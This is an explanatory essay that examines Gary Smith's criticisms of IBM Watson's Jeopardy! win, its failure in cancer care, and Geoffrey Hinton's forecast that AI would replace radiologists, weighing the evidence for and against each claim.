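# Gary Smith on IBM Watson, AI in medicine and the replacement of radiologists

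## Who is Gary Smith, and what did he think Watson's Jeopardy! win proved?

Gary Smith (born 1945) is an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College in California and a writer on statistical error. He earned his doctorate at Yale in 1971, studied financial markets, and also rechecked odd published findings, such as the claim that famous people can postpone their deaths until after a birthday, which he and a student found to be false. Artificial intelligence has been one of his main targets since *The AI Delusion* (2018). In *Distrust* (2023), he argues that inflated faith in AI threatens the standing of science, as do conspiracy theories and bad research practice. He holds that computers process medical text, records and images without understanding them, so they should not replace doctors. His best-known examples are IBM's Watson and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast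 about radiologists. Watson, a question-answering computer, beat two champions of the US quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to turn it into a medical adviser.

Many of Smith's medical pieces appeared in Mind Matters, an online magazine tied to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. In a note under its 2019 interview with Smith, *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a “fraud”*, the magazine asks readers to support the center "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", roughly the doctrine that human beings differ in kind from animals and machines. His publisher therefore has a stake in whether machines can match people, and its headlines sometimes go further than he does, though neither fact makes him wrong.

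### Words, numbers and what they stand for

Smith's core argument, as he put it in the interview, is that a computer can count words, look up their definitions and find rhymes for them, "but it doesn't actually know what they mean." He compared it to Nigel Richards, who won the French Scrabble championship twice without understanding the words he spelled. The comparison is a good one, but it also shows that it is possible to perform well without understanding, which Smith does not pursue. He often goes from claiming that a system doesn't understand to concluding that it won't perform well, without arguing for that step.

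He makes the same complaint about numbers. Software fits equations to data without regard to what the data represent, so it cannot tell a relationship with a reason behind it from a coincidence. He therefore dislikes data mining, by which he means searching data for patterns without first having a reason to expect them. In Mind Matters' *AI Delusions* he described the results as "coincidental correlations on steroids".

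A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 variables as predictors of stock prices, and none of them is related to stock prices. At the usual 5% level of significance, each variable still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, so the expected number of false findings is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. With 10,000 unrelated variables it is 500, which is why Smith thinks bigger data can make the problem worse. His favourite real example is the Super Bowl indicator, a sportswriter's joke from 1978 that linked the winner of the American football final to the stock market's next move. Its success rate was once above 90%, but from 2007 to 2017 it was about as accurate as a coin toss.

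Testing mined patterns on data that played no part in finding them partly solves this problem. Smith himself had earlier recommended it, as the philosopher Harris (2023) points out in *External and internal threats to scientific credibility*, a review of *Distrust*. If the 50 false predictors are tested on a new, independent sample, about 2.5 survive, and a third round will usually leave none. A computer can run this test because it doesn't require understanding what the variables mean, so the claim that a computer cannot separate sense from nonsense is too strong. However, the test fails when the new data share the flaws of the old, and somebody has to insist on running it.

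### How Watson answered a clue

On Jeopardy! the host reads a clue, three contestants race to press a buzzer, and a wrong answer costs money. According to Smith, Watson would "rummage through Wikipedia-like sources", find the words of the clue and match them to a name. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), IBM's own technical account, gives a much more involved description.

The system first analyzed the clue's grammar, looked for puns and for smaller clues within it, and picked out the word that indicates the type of answer, such as "this maneuver" in a clue about chess. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and other texts, with no connection to the internet, and retrieved several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250.

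A lightweight filter cut the candidates to roughly 100. The system then searched again with each candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the retrieved passages. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" and a retrieved sentence stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another program compares the grammatical structure of the clue and the sentence, and scores Nixon higher because the clue describes the person who was pardoned.

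Watson then merged duplicates (Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe are one candidate) and combined the scores, using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers. This produced a ranked list of answers, each with a confidence, or estimated probability of being right. Watson buzzed if the top confidence cleared a threshold that changed with the state of the game. The whole process took two hours per clue on one processor, but only three to five seconds when spread over about 2,500 processor cores.

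Some of this supports Smith quite directly. David Ferrucci, who led the project, and his colleagues define the answer-type word as one the system identifies "without any attempt to understand its semantics". Ferrucci later said in Aventine's podcast *And the winner is…Watson!* that his team had in effect turned an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one. IBM described Watson more loosely in public. Its official history, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, says the machine could "understand questions posed in natural language".

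But Watson did more than find the words and match them to a name. IBM's team tried plain text search as a baseline, and its confidence scores were nearly useless. When asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, text search favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute had put the two countries in the news. Watson used geographical and grammatical evidence to correctly rank Argentina first. Even if this isn't understanding, it filters out a fair number of bad answers.

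### Was the win weaker than it looked?

Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Smith objects first to the buzzer. The human players had to see a light before they could buzz in, while Watson received an electronic signal that, he says, "got there faster and was processed faster".

According to IBM, the first half of that is wrong. Before the match, the IBM researcher Gondek (2010) explained in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that the signal went out at exactly the moment the light came on, and that Watson had to press an ordinary contestant's button with a mechanical thumb. IBM and Sony, which owns the show, had fought for months over details such as the thumb, according to McKinsey's *Changing the game*. Gondek adds that the best players time their press to the host's last word, so they can press sooner than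 anyone who waits for the light, as Watson had to.

Smith is right about the second half. Anticipating the light is risky because a player who presses too early loses half a second, and people need at least a tenth of a second to respond once it comes on. Watson could press in about ten milliseconds when its confidence in an answer was high. In one round it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues. Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson edges Harvard students in Jeopardy quiz* reported that Jennings called the games "scrupulously fair" but thought Watson could not yet beat top players without its buzzer advantage.

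That concedes a lot to Smith, but only about the margin of victory, because buzzing quickly helps only a player who has the right answer. In IBM's tests on clues the system had not seen, with no buzzer involved, Watson attempted about 70% and got about 85% of those right. Winners of ordinary games typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. In his record run of 74 wins, Jennings answered 62% on average and got 92% of those right. The comparison is imperfect, because the human figures cover only clues on which the player buzzed in first. Still, it places Watson at the level of Jeopardy! winners, though perhaps not at Jennings's level.

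The televised match is weak evidence either way. Ferrucci put Watson's chance of losing at 25% to 28%, and he thinks Jennings could have won if Jennings, rather than Watson, had found the last Daily Double, a hidden clue on which players can bet their entire score. Watson's record in 56 practice matches against champion-level players is better evidence. It won nearly seven in ten of them, according to the journalist Stephen Baker in Smart Data Collective's *WSJ questions and comments about Watson*.

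Smith's second objection is to the clues. In *The AI Delusion* he says IBM feared the show's writers would use puns and double meanings to trip up the machine, so the two sides agreed to draw clues at random from those already written but never used. Mind Matters' *IBM’s Watson Is NOT Our New Computer Overlord* quotes this passage and calls the draw a fair solution, yet it also describes the questions as "softball" and "dumbed-down". These descriptions contradict each other, because drawing at random from the show's unused clues doesn't change their difficulty. IBM and the producers did exclude clues with pictures or sound, and clues that need a spoken explanation from the host.

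Watson was also not as "helpless" with wordplay as Smith said in 2019, though nobody would say it had a sense of humour. Puzzle categories made up 2% to 3% of clues and stayed in the contest. IBM's system split these clues in two. If one half led to *A Hard Day's Night* and the other to *Night of the Living Dead*, it joined the titles at the shared word. For puns, it relied on trigger words in the category name, such as "sounds like", Ferrucci explained in Popular Science's *In Warmup Match, Jeopardy All-Stars Defeated By IBM’s Supercomputer Watson*.

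Watson also made a mistake at the end of the first game. Under the heading "US Cities", the players had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. Smith's explanation is that Watson apparently failed to identify what "it" referred to in the second part of the clue. Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* reproduces a different explanation from Ferrucci, who said that the system probably had not taken into account that the city must be in the United States, that there are American towns called Toronto, and that the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League.

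Either explanation of the mistake supports Smith's argument, since anyone who knows what a US city is would have ruled out Toronto. But he leaves out Watson's low confidence, which was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Watson would not have buzzed on a normal clue, but the final round requires every player to answer. It bet only $947. For a doctor, a wrong suggestion marked with 14% confidence is much less dangerous than one with no confidence level shown. Jennings drew a less comforting lesson in the Aventine podcast, saying that when such a machine errs, it does not err like a weak human player and can "go off the rails".

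The last item is an IBM commercial in which Watson tells Bob Dylan that it has read all his lyrics and that their main themes are that time passes and love fades. Roger Schank, a pioneer of AI research and a friend of Smith's, was furious. He wrote in 2016 that Dylan was a protest singer, and that only a "dumb computer counting words" would miss the Vietnam War because the songs do not mention it. Schank called Watson a fraud, though he aimed the charge at the ads and allowed that its word-crunching might be valuable to some people. Smith treats the episode as evidence about what computers can do, but a commercial is a poor test of that. It is better evidence of what IBM wanted its customers to believe, which became important once the customers were hospitals.

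### The 50% figure

Smith's most testable claim in the 2019 interview is that computers got about 50% in a "semiannual" contest on working out what a pronoun refers to, "because they really do not understand what words mean." If someone says they can't cut down a tree with an axe "because it is too small", people see at once that "it" is the axe. If "small" is changed to "thick", "it" becomes the tree. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after an example in the computer scientist Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. People score around 95% on them. Guessing scores 50%, and so does a rule such as always choosing the nearest noun, because it gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong.

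According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Hector Levesque, not Winograd, proposed the test in 2010, and the contest took place only once, in 2016, not semiannually. The best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems, and the others did no better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection, 57.1%, to 2018. Smith's figure was therefore fair for 2016 and not far off in 2018, but it was out of date by the end of the year he gave it. Kocijan and colleagues list 72.5% in May 2019, 89.0% on a related set in June, and 90.1% in November.

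Kocijan and colleagues think the models of November 2019 did not understand words. Their opinion carries weight because one of them, Ernest Davis, wrote most of the schemas. They found that the test had been weaker than its designers believed. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences, association alone is enough to find the answer. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and something needs repairing, it is the roof. They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed high scores to lax scoring, leftover patterns and answers leaking in from the training text, and found that scores dropped significantly after they corrected for these. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of problem without addressing understanding.

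If Kocijan and colleagues are right, Smith may keep his premise that the machines did not understand, but not the conclusion he drew from it. He had said that computers *can't* answer the question about the axe because they do not know what "it" refers to, and soon afterwards computers were answering nine in ten questions of that kind. Either they had acquired the knowledge, or the task never required it. In both cases, even being sure that a system lacks understanding does not tell us what it will fail to do.

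Much the same happened to an example in *Distrust*, for which Smith had repeatedly asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The replies were absurd and contradictory, which he explained by saying that the model lives in "Math World" and not in ours. Harris asked the same question of a Microsoft chatbot built on the later GPT-4. It warned him against doing so every time, but then made simple mathematical errors when he asked about other things. Harris concluded that such models are more useful than Smith allows, and also more dangerous, because the good answers encourage people to believe the bad ones.

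## Why did Watson fail in hospitals, and does Smith's explanation hold?

The day after the match, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that Ferrucci warned his business colleagues not to promise too much. He told them that his team had built Watson to spot word patterns and predict answers to trivia, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. They heard him out politely, and he left the company the next year.

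Executives chose health care, the largest industry in the United States and one that produces a lot of data. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, called it the company's "moon shot". Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended a narrower use, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he told Lohr. IBM started with cancer treatment.

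In Mind Matters' *Doctors Won't Be Obsolete Anytime Soon*, from March 2021, Smith quotes an IBM senior vice president who spoke in 2011 of creating "a 'Dr. Watson,' if you will." The label was less official than the quote suggests. According to O'Reilly's *David and Goliath*, a chapter of the physician Robert Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*, the media seized on the name, but IBM's staff avoided it because it sounded cocky. Smith quotes another passage from the book but leaves this out. Even so, Vuori (2023), a business-school case study, describes senior managers and the media claiming that Watson would soon surpass the sharpest doctors.

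### What IBM sold, and what became of it

Two leading cancer centers began working with IBM in 2012, and Smith conflates their projects. Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York agreed to train a system that IBM would sell to other hospitals as Watson for Oncology. MD Anderson in Houston set out to build its own tool, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which would read a patient's electronic medical record (EMR) and the research literature, then recommend treatments. Companies usually pay research centers to work on their products. MD Anderson instead paid for its project, though it would have owned the result.

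IBM set up Watson Health as a separate business in 2015 and spent about $4 billion on four companies, Phytel, Explorys, Merge and Truven, which held medical data, billing records and scans. Truven alone cost $2.6 billion, according to *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017). By 2017 Watson Health employed 7,000 people, and hospitals were paying $200 to $1,000 per patient for its products.

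In February 2017 news outlets reported on a scathing University of Texas audit of the MD Anderson project, which IBM had stopped supporting five months earlier. That September the medical news site STAT found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted Watson for Oncology. In July 2018 it published parts of internal IBM slides that were much harsher. *IBM sells Watson Health assets to investment firm Francisco Partners* mentions that IBM laid off some of Watson Health's staff that year, and Smith blames the layoffs on doctors' disillusionment. By mid-2021 IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology.

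In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm that wanted its databases and imaging software rather than an AI doctor. The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology, according to Ridley's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*. The unit reportedly had revenue of $1 billion a year but had never made a profit, according to AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022). The sale closed that summer, and the business became Merative, an Ann Arbor, Michigan, company serving hospitals, insurers, employers and governments (Imaging Technology News, 2022).

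The consulting firm McKinsey shared IBM's optimism. It forecast that AI would make nurses 30% to 50% more productive, cut health care costs by 5% to 9%, and save developed countries up to 2% of gross domestic product. Smith and his co-author Jeffrey Funk mocked these forecasts in a 2021 article for Slate, which The Wire Science reprinted. They say that IBM's boasts had swayed McKinsey, but they don't show it. One product's failure cannot refute forecasts about AI across health care, but Watson's record in hospitals came nowhere near supporting them.

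### Could Watson tell good research from bad?

Smith explained Watson's failure in *Why Was IBM Watson a Flop in Medicine?* (Mind Matters, 2019). He said Watson could look up symptoms, cures and articles but could not tell "which medical articles are reasonable and which are bull". In 2021 he added that such systems cannot reliably detect when later studies have reversed an earlier result.

His interviewer, the engineer Robert J. Marks, asked whether IBM's business practices might be to blame instead. Smith answered that he didn't know "how much to weight them", but was "pretty confident" that the lack of understanding explained a lot of the failure. That answer is reasonable for someone judging from outside, and more careful than his 2021 article, in which he doesn't mention management.

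Smith's explanation fits Watson for Oncology poorly, because people did the sorting that he says a computer cannot do. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of STAT's 2017 investigation, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three Sloan Kettering oncologists met with five IBM engineers and decided, for different kinds of patient, which treatments the system should show in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) or red (not recommended). The system searched the literature only for studies to display beside its advice, and Sloan Kettering had picked some of those too.

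Smith is closer to right about reversed findings. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that a single conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson could not keep up because someone had to enter the new literature and cases. Smith is right that the machine could not detect the change by itself, but IBM could have planned for enough staff to update it by hand.

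His explanation better fits the studies Watson displayed to support its advice. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson would suggest a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally gives only when the cancer has spread there. It would support this with a study of the same drug and disease, but in patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and it could not explain its choice. This is the kind of mistake Smith has in mind.

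The best support for Smith's explanation comes from Watson's trouble with patients' records, not research papers. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to handle the acronyms, shorthand and human errors in the records. In Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, Ari Caroline, who worked on the Sloan Kettering project, gives an example from breast cancer. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know whether the tumor is HER2-positive, meaning that it carries a particular biological marker. The billing code doesn't record this, so the doctor writes it in the notes, which Watson read badly. In Strickland (2019), *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said more generally that AI systems missed ambiguities and subtle clues in medical text that a human doctor would notice.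 He also thought that such systems could be useful without full understanding, a point Smith rarely concedes.

Caroline adds that Watson made recommendations even when it lacked the necessary information. On Jeopardy!, its low confidence in "Toronto" had at least been a warning that the answer might be wrong.

Watson was rather good at searching the literature. At the University of North Carolina, doctors and engineers used it to connect gene mutations mentioned in thousands of papers with a patient's genetic profile. Lohr reports that it sometimes pointed to treatments the physicians might have missed. IBM discontinued the resulting product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020 because it was not useful or flexible enough to sell well, rather than because it couldn't find anything worthwhile in the journals.

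### The quotation that belongs to another product

Smith writes in his March 2021 article that MD Anderson dropped Watson, after spending five years and $60 million on it, because of "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." The amount is about right, but the rest of his account is mostly wrong.

The quoted words come from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). They describe Watson for Oncology, the Sloan Kettering product. STAT took them from slides that Andrew Norden, then Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, presented in June and July 2017. IBM had withdrawn from the MD Anderson project in September 2016, so the hospital cannot have ended it because of those slides. The two systems shared some technology, so bad advice from one is a reason to suspect the other, but it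 is not evidence of why MD Anderson stopped.

Even the word "fired" is doubtful. Ars Technica reported in 2017 that IBM withdrew after the project stalled several times, while the hospital said it had put the project on hold and was inviting bids from other companies. The project began in 2012 and lasted about four years, not five.

The slides are damning about the product they describe. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients, with the number of cases ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Meanwhile, IBM executives had been telling customers that the system's advice was based on data from real patients. Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases by saying that old records don't reflect the newest standards of care. That is a fair point, but it doesn't excuse what the executives said.

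Norden's example of unsafe advice involved a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug which carries an official warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering believes that this happened in testing and that no real patient received the advice. Casey Ross, one of the STAT reporters, said on the Aventine podcast that they "never got any examples of patient harm."

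The mistake shows poor engineering and poor checking at least as clearly as it shows a lack of understanding. The case seems to support Smith because anyone who knows what bleeding is would have spotted the danger. But a simple rule comparing the patient's listed conditions with the drug's warning would also have caught it, without any understanding of bleeding.

### What the auditors found

The University of Texas audit is mainly about money. Auditors put the cost at $62.1 million, of which about $39 million went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC. The total excludes the hospital's own staff time and computing. The hospital made most of the agreements without competitive bidding. Some fees were just below the amount that required board approval, and the hospital paid invoices whether or not it had received the services. It also spent donations that had not yet arrived,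 which left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

The auditors expressly declined to judge the quality of the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* quotes their warning that readers should not take the results as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system". They did report that, according to the cancer specialists, the lung cancer version had reached nearly 90% accuracy in an internal pilot. That result is promising, but it doesn't prove that the tool was ready for patients.

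Watson went no further at MD Anderson partly because the hospital switched to a new electronic medical record system and nobody adapted Watson to work with it, which cut it off from current patient data. Chin had kept the project outside the hospital's normal IT approval process, arguing that it was research. Planned pilots at other hospitals never happened. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, blames poor leadership and suspects that the other hospitals refused to upload confidential patient records to MD Anderson's system. Chin disputed the audit and questioned the auditors' objectivity.

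### The $15 billion

Smith also writes that IBM spent "more than $15 billion on Dr. Watson", but he names no source and does not say what the figure covers. Lohr says only that IBM invested billions in Watson Health, including more than $4 billion on acquisitions, and that $4 billion is less than a third of Smith's total. IBM used it to buy established data companies rather than a medical adviser, and the $62 million MD Anderson spent was the hospital's own money. Smith's figure may include research, salaries and advertising for Watson in every industry, so without a breakdown it should not be treated as the amount IBM spent on Watson as a medical adviser.

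If the reported sale price is roughly right, IBM got back about a quarter of what it had paid for the acquisitions. What computers can or can't understand doesn't explain all of that loss. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, Phytel, Explorys and Truven were market leaders with plenty of customers when IBM bought them, and they shrank after IBM absorbed them.

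### Did patients do better?

Smith's claim that there was no peer-reviewed evidence that Watson improved patients' health is better supported. In September 2017 STAT found only conference abstracts about Watson for Oncology, and all but one of the studies were done by a paying customer or included IBM staff as authors. IBM said it had presented data in peer-reviewed journals, but it had not completed any study of the effect on patients. STAT reported this about three years before Smith's article, though nothing in Lohr's 2021 history suggests that such a study had appeared in the meantime.

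IBM had studies of agreement, in which doctors compared Watson's recommendations with their own. Science-Based Medicine lists results from 2017. At a hospital in Bangalore, agreement was 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer. A hospital in Bangkok found 83% agreement across several cancers. One in Incheon, South Korea, found 73% for colon cancer but only 43% for stomach cancer, which IBM attributed to different treatment guidelines. In Copenhagen, agreement was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson.

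None of these numbers measures whether patients lived longer. A system that always agreed with doctors would not change their patients' care, and low agreement is evidence of bad advice only if the doctors' choices turn out to be better. The most interesting case was a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where generalists followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. Copying Sloan Kettering might well have improved care there, and that hospital was the best place to test whether it did.

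IBM had reasons to avoid testing Watson rigorously. Norden said in his slides that the agreement studies had a design "that makes negative findings unlikely", and warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". In public, he had dismissed the demand for a clinical trial by asking whether anyone had ever run one on parachutes. The comparison assumes that Watson's benefit is obvious, which a trial would have to show.

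### Would a Watson that understood have succeeded?

If Watson had understood every word it read, it would have coped with doctors' notes and might have caught the bleeding patient and Kang's mismatched study, but it would still have had too little evidence to work with. David Howard, a health policy researcher at Emory University, argues in remarks that Mind Matters reproduces that doctors have too little information, rather than too much, as IBM thought. He says that only a handful of published articles are high-quality randomized trials, and that oncologists often have to choose between drugs that no trial has compared directly.

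The oncologists in the bladder cancer session ran into this problem. When they reached patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, one complained that there was no evidence for which treatments should be green. Even a perfect reader of the literature would have found the same gap. Chin hoped to fill such gaps by finding patterns in patients' records. But she thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more.

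The Sloan Kettering doctors who trained Watson used their own judgment where the evidence was thin. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". It is probably the best explanation for the complaints from abroad. Doctors in Denmark and the Netherlands objected to a system built on the preferences of a few Americans, and in South Korea the national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Smith's usual remedy for machines that don't understand is human judgment. Watson for Oncology already relied heavily on human judgment, but all of it came from one hospital, and some customers thought they were getting a worldwide opinion.

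Even with the same technology, Kohn's drug-reaction project might have worked if IBM had promised less, and the gene-matching in North Carolina did partly work. Caroline wanted a long research effort to teach Watson to read clinical notes, but he ended up dealing with IBM's corporate side, which wanted data and doctors' time. Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a Harvard case study of the MD Anderson project, told Lohr that the project's planners "chose the highest bar possible" for an immature technology.

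Smith is right that Watson's weak grasp of language helped cause its failure, but this doesn't explain the failure on its own. The weakness did the most damage when Watson read patients' notes, rather than when it ranked journal articles, where Smith places the problem. It mattered so much because IBM chose a task that depended on reading those notes well, then sold the product before anyone had shown that it helped patients.

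## Was Smith right that AI would not soon replace radiologists?

Radiologists are doctors who read X-rays, CT scans and other medical images for signs of disease. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." That longer period ended in November 2026. The New Republic includes this hedge, but many retellings leave it out.

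Hinton claimed that AI would read images better than radiologists and that radiologists would therefore not be needed. Smith rejected both claims. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, thinks the claim about reading images was within Hinton's expertise but the advice to stop training radiologists was outside it.

Hinton has since given up his claim about radiologists' jobs but not his claim about image analysis. He told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Two months later, in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been off "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative doctors are. Taken literally, that means 2031, though he declined to be held to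 that date. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it a bad prediction and said he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but doesn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

The revised forecast is much narrower than the original. In 2016 Hinton had also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down, which implied that they would lose their jobs.

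### Smith's case in 2021

Smith and Jeffrey Funk replied to Hinton in Quartz in June 2021. They quoted his forecast of five years but left out his mention of ten, and even the five years had a few months left. But the number of radiologists working in the United States had grown by about 7% between 2015 and 2019, and there was a shortage. Smith and Funk blamed the slow spread of AI on "poor performance", which they attributed to programs that fit curves to pixels without knowing what the pixels show.

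Smith and Funk's main evidence on adoption was a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, the profession's US association. About a third of respondents used AI in their practice, and together they used 67 tools. Of these tools, 34% were for interpreting images, and the rest were for tasks such as managing work lists or sharpening pictures. They concluded that "only about 11% of radiologists" used AI for interpretation.

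The 11% figure seems to be 33% × 34%, which multiplies a share of radiologists by a share of tools. Suppose 33 of every 100 radiologists use AI, and each has three tools, one of which interprets images. Then a third of the tools interpret images, but 33 radiologists use AI for interpretation, not 11. An Indian study that restates the survey, *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, lists the main uses as brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and abnormal mammograms. All of these uses involve interpreting images, so the true figure was probably well above 11%.

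They also wrote that only 5.7% of users said AI always works, "while 94% reported inconsistent performance." These figures add up to about 100%, so the 94% appears to include everyone who didn't say "always". By this standard, a tool that works 99 times in 100 would be inconsistent, and so would human radiologists, whose error rates on diagnostic images are 3% to 5%, according to Knowable Magazine. Performance was not the only obstacle. Ridley reports in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* that most of those with no plans to buy AI were unconvinced of its benefits, and also mentions the lack of reimbursement.

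Smith and Funk have a stronger argument when they quote Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher. Ng said that a model trained and tested on scans from Stanford Hospital can match radiologists there but do significantly worse at an older hospital down the street, where the machine is older and the technician works a little differently. A human radiologist, he said, can do just fine at the older hospital. This difference between a system's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

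Later evidence supports Ng. Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the 2024 models whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested on data from only one hospital. A radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks in the image. Smith would say the model doesn't understand what a staple is, and it's hard to disagree. But Ng concluded that the models "still need a lot of work", which describes an engineering problem rather than a limit on what AI can do.

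### The wagon that looked like a brain

The Quartz article describes tests of image recognition programs on pictures of a wagon. Clarifai labeled the wagon a business with 98% confidence. A Wolfram program labeled it a badminton racket, then a cigar cutter when the wagon was red, and a paper clip when the red wagon was on a slope.

CLIP, a program from OpenAI, scores how well a picture fits each of several labels that the user supplies. Given a picture of a white wagon and the choices wagon, sign, goal posts and badminton racket, it gave "goal posts" 80% and "wagon" 3%. When the only choices were "healthy brain" and "brain with tumor", it gave "healthy brain" 76%.

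The 76% means much less than it seems to. CLIP turns the picture and each label into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are on a scale from −1 to 1. If sᵢ is the similarity for label i, the program computes the probability of that label as

pᵢ = exp(100 × sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100 × sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels on offer. The probabilities therefore always add up to one, even if every label is wrong. With two labels, 76% against 24% means that the similarities differ by ln(0.76/0.24)/100, or about 0.012. "Healthy brain" fitted the wagon very slightly less badly than "brain with tumor" did, and CLIP had no way of answering "neither".

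The formula also explains some of the fickleness that Smith and Funk complain about. Changing "racket" to "racquet" changes one term in the sum, and therefore all four probabilities. The test with four labels is still a failure, because "wagon" was one of the labels and CLIP gave goal posts a higher probability.

The experiment shows that image programs can be confidently wrong about a picture unlike those they trained on, and the staples are a medical example of the same problem. It doesn't show how often a program trained on chest scans misreads them. Mind Matters' *Artificial Unintelligence*, which covers what appears to be the same experiment, calls the picture a "rudimentary drawing", and a radiology tool would never have to read one. The test that matters is scans from an unfamiliar hospital, which the article had already covered with Ng's example.

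Smith and Funk also cite a study of "hundreds" of programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest scans, 85% of which failed a check of quality and reproducibility and none of which were nearly ready for clinics. The study is a review that Michael Roberts and colleagues published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 remained after a first screening. Of those 415, 353 (85%) failed the quality check, and the other 62 received a full assessment.

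The review gives Smith one of his best examples. Some developers had used scans of small children as their cases without COVID-19 and scans of adults as their cases with it, so a program could score well by telling children from adults. This is the kind of curve-fitting that Smith complains about. But the developers chose the data in a hurry during a pandemic, and a careful researcher could have spotted the problem.

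The statistician Andrew Gelman (2021), responding in *ai-promised-to-revolutionize-radiology-but-so-far-its-failing* to the article, which Smith had sent him, agreed that Hinton had been wrong about training radiologists. But he thought that AI "will only get better, not worse" and would soon be useful at least as an aid. He also offered a reason for slow adoption unrelated to whether AI understands. Some 17 years earlier, he and his colleagues had published a better way to analyze a common laboratory test, but the machines were still running "the same old crappy software" because nobody had turned the method into a usable product.

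### Did AI get better at reading scans?

Software had disappointed radiologists before. In 1998, after promising trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms, described in Works in Progress, found that clinics using the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

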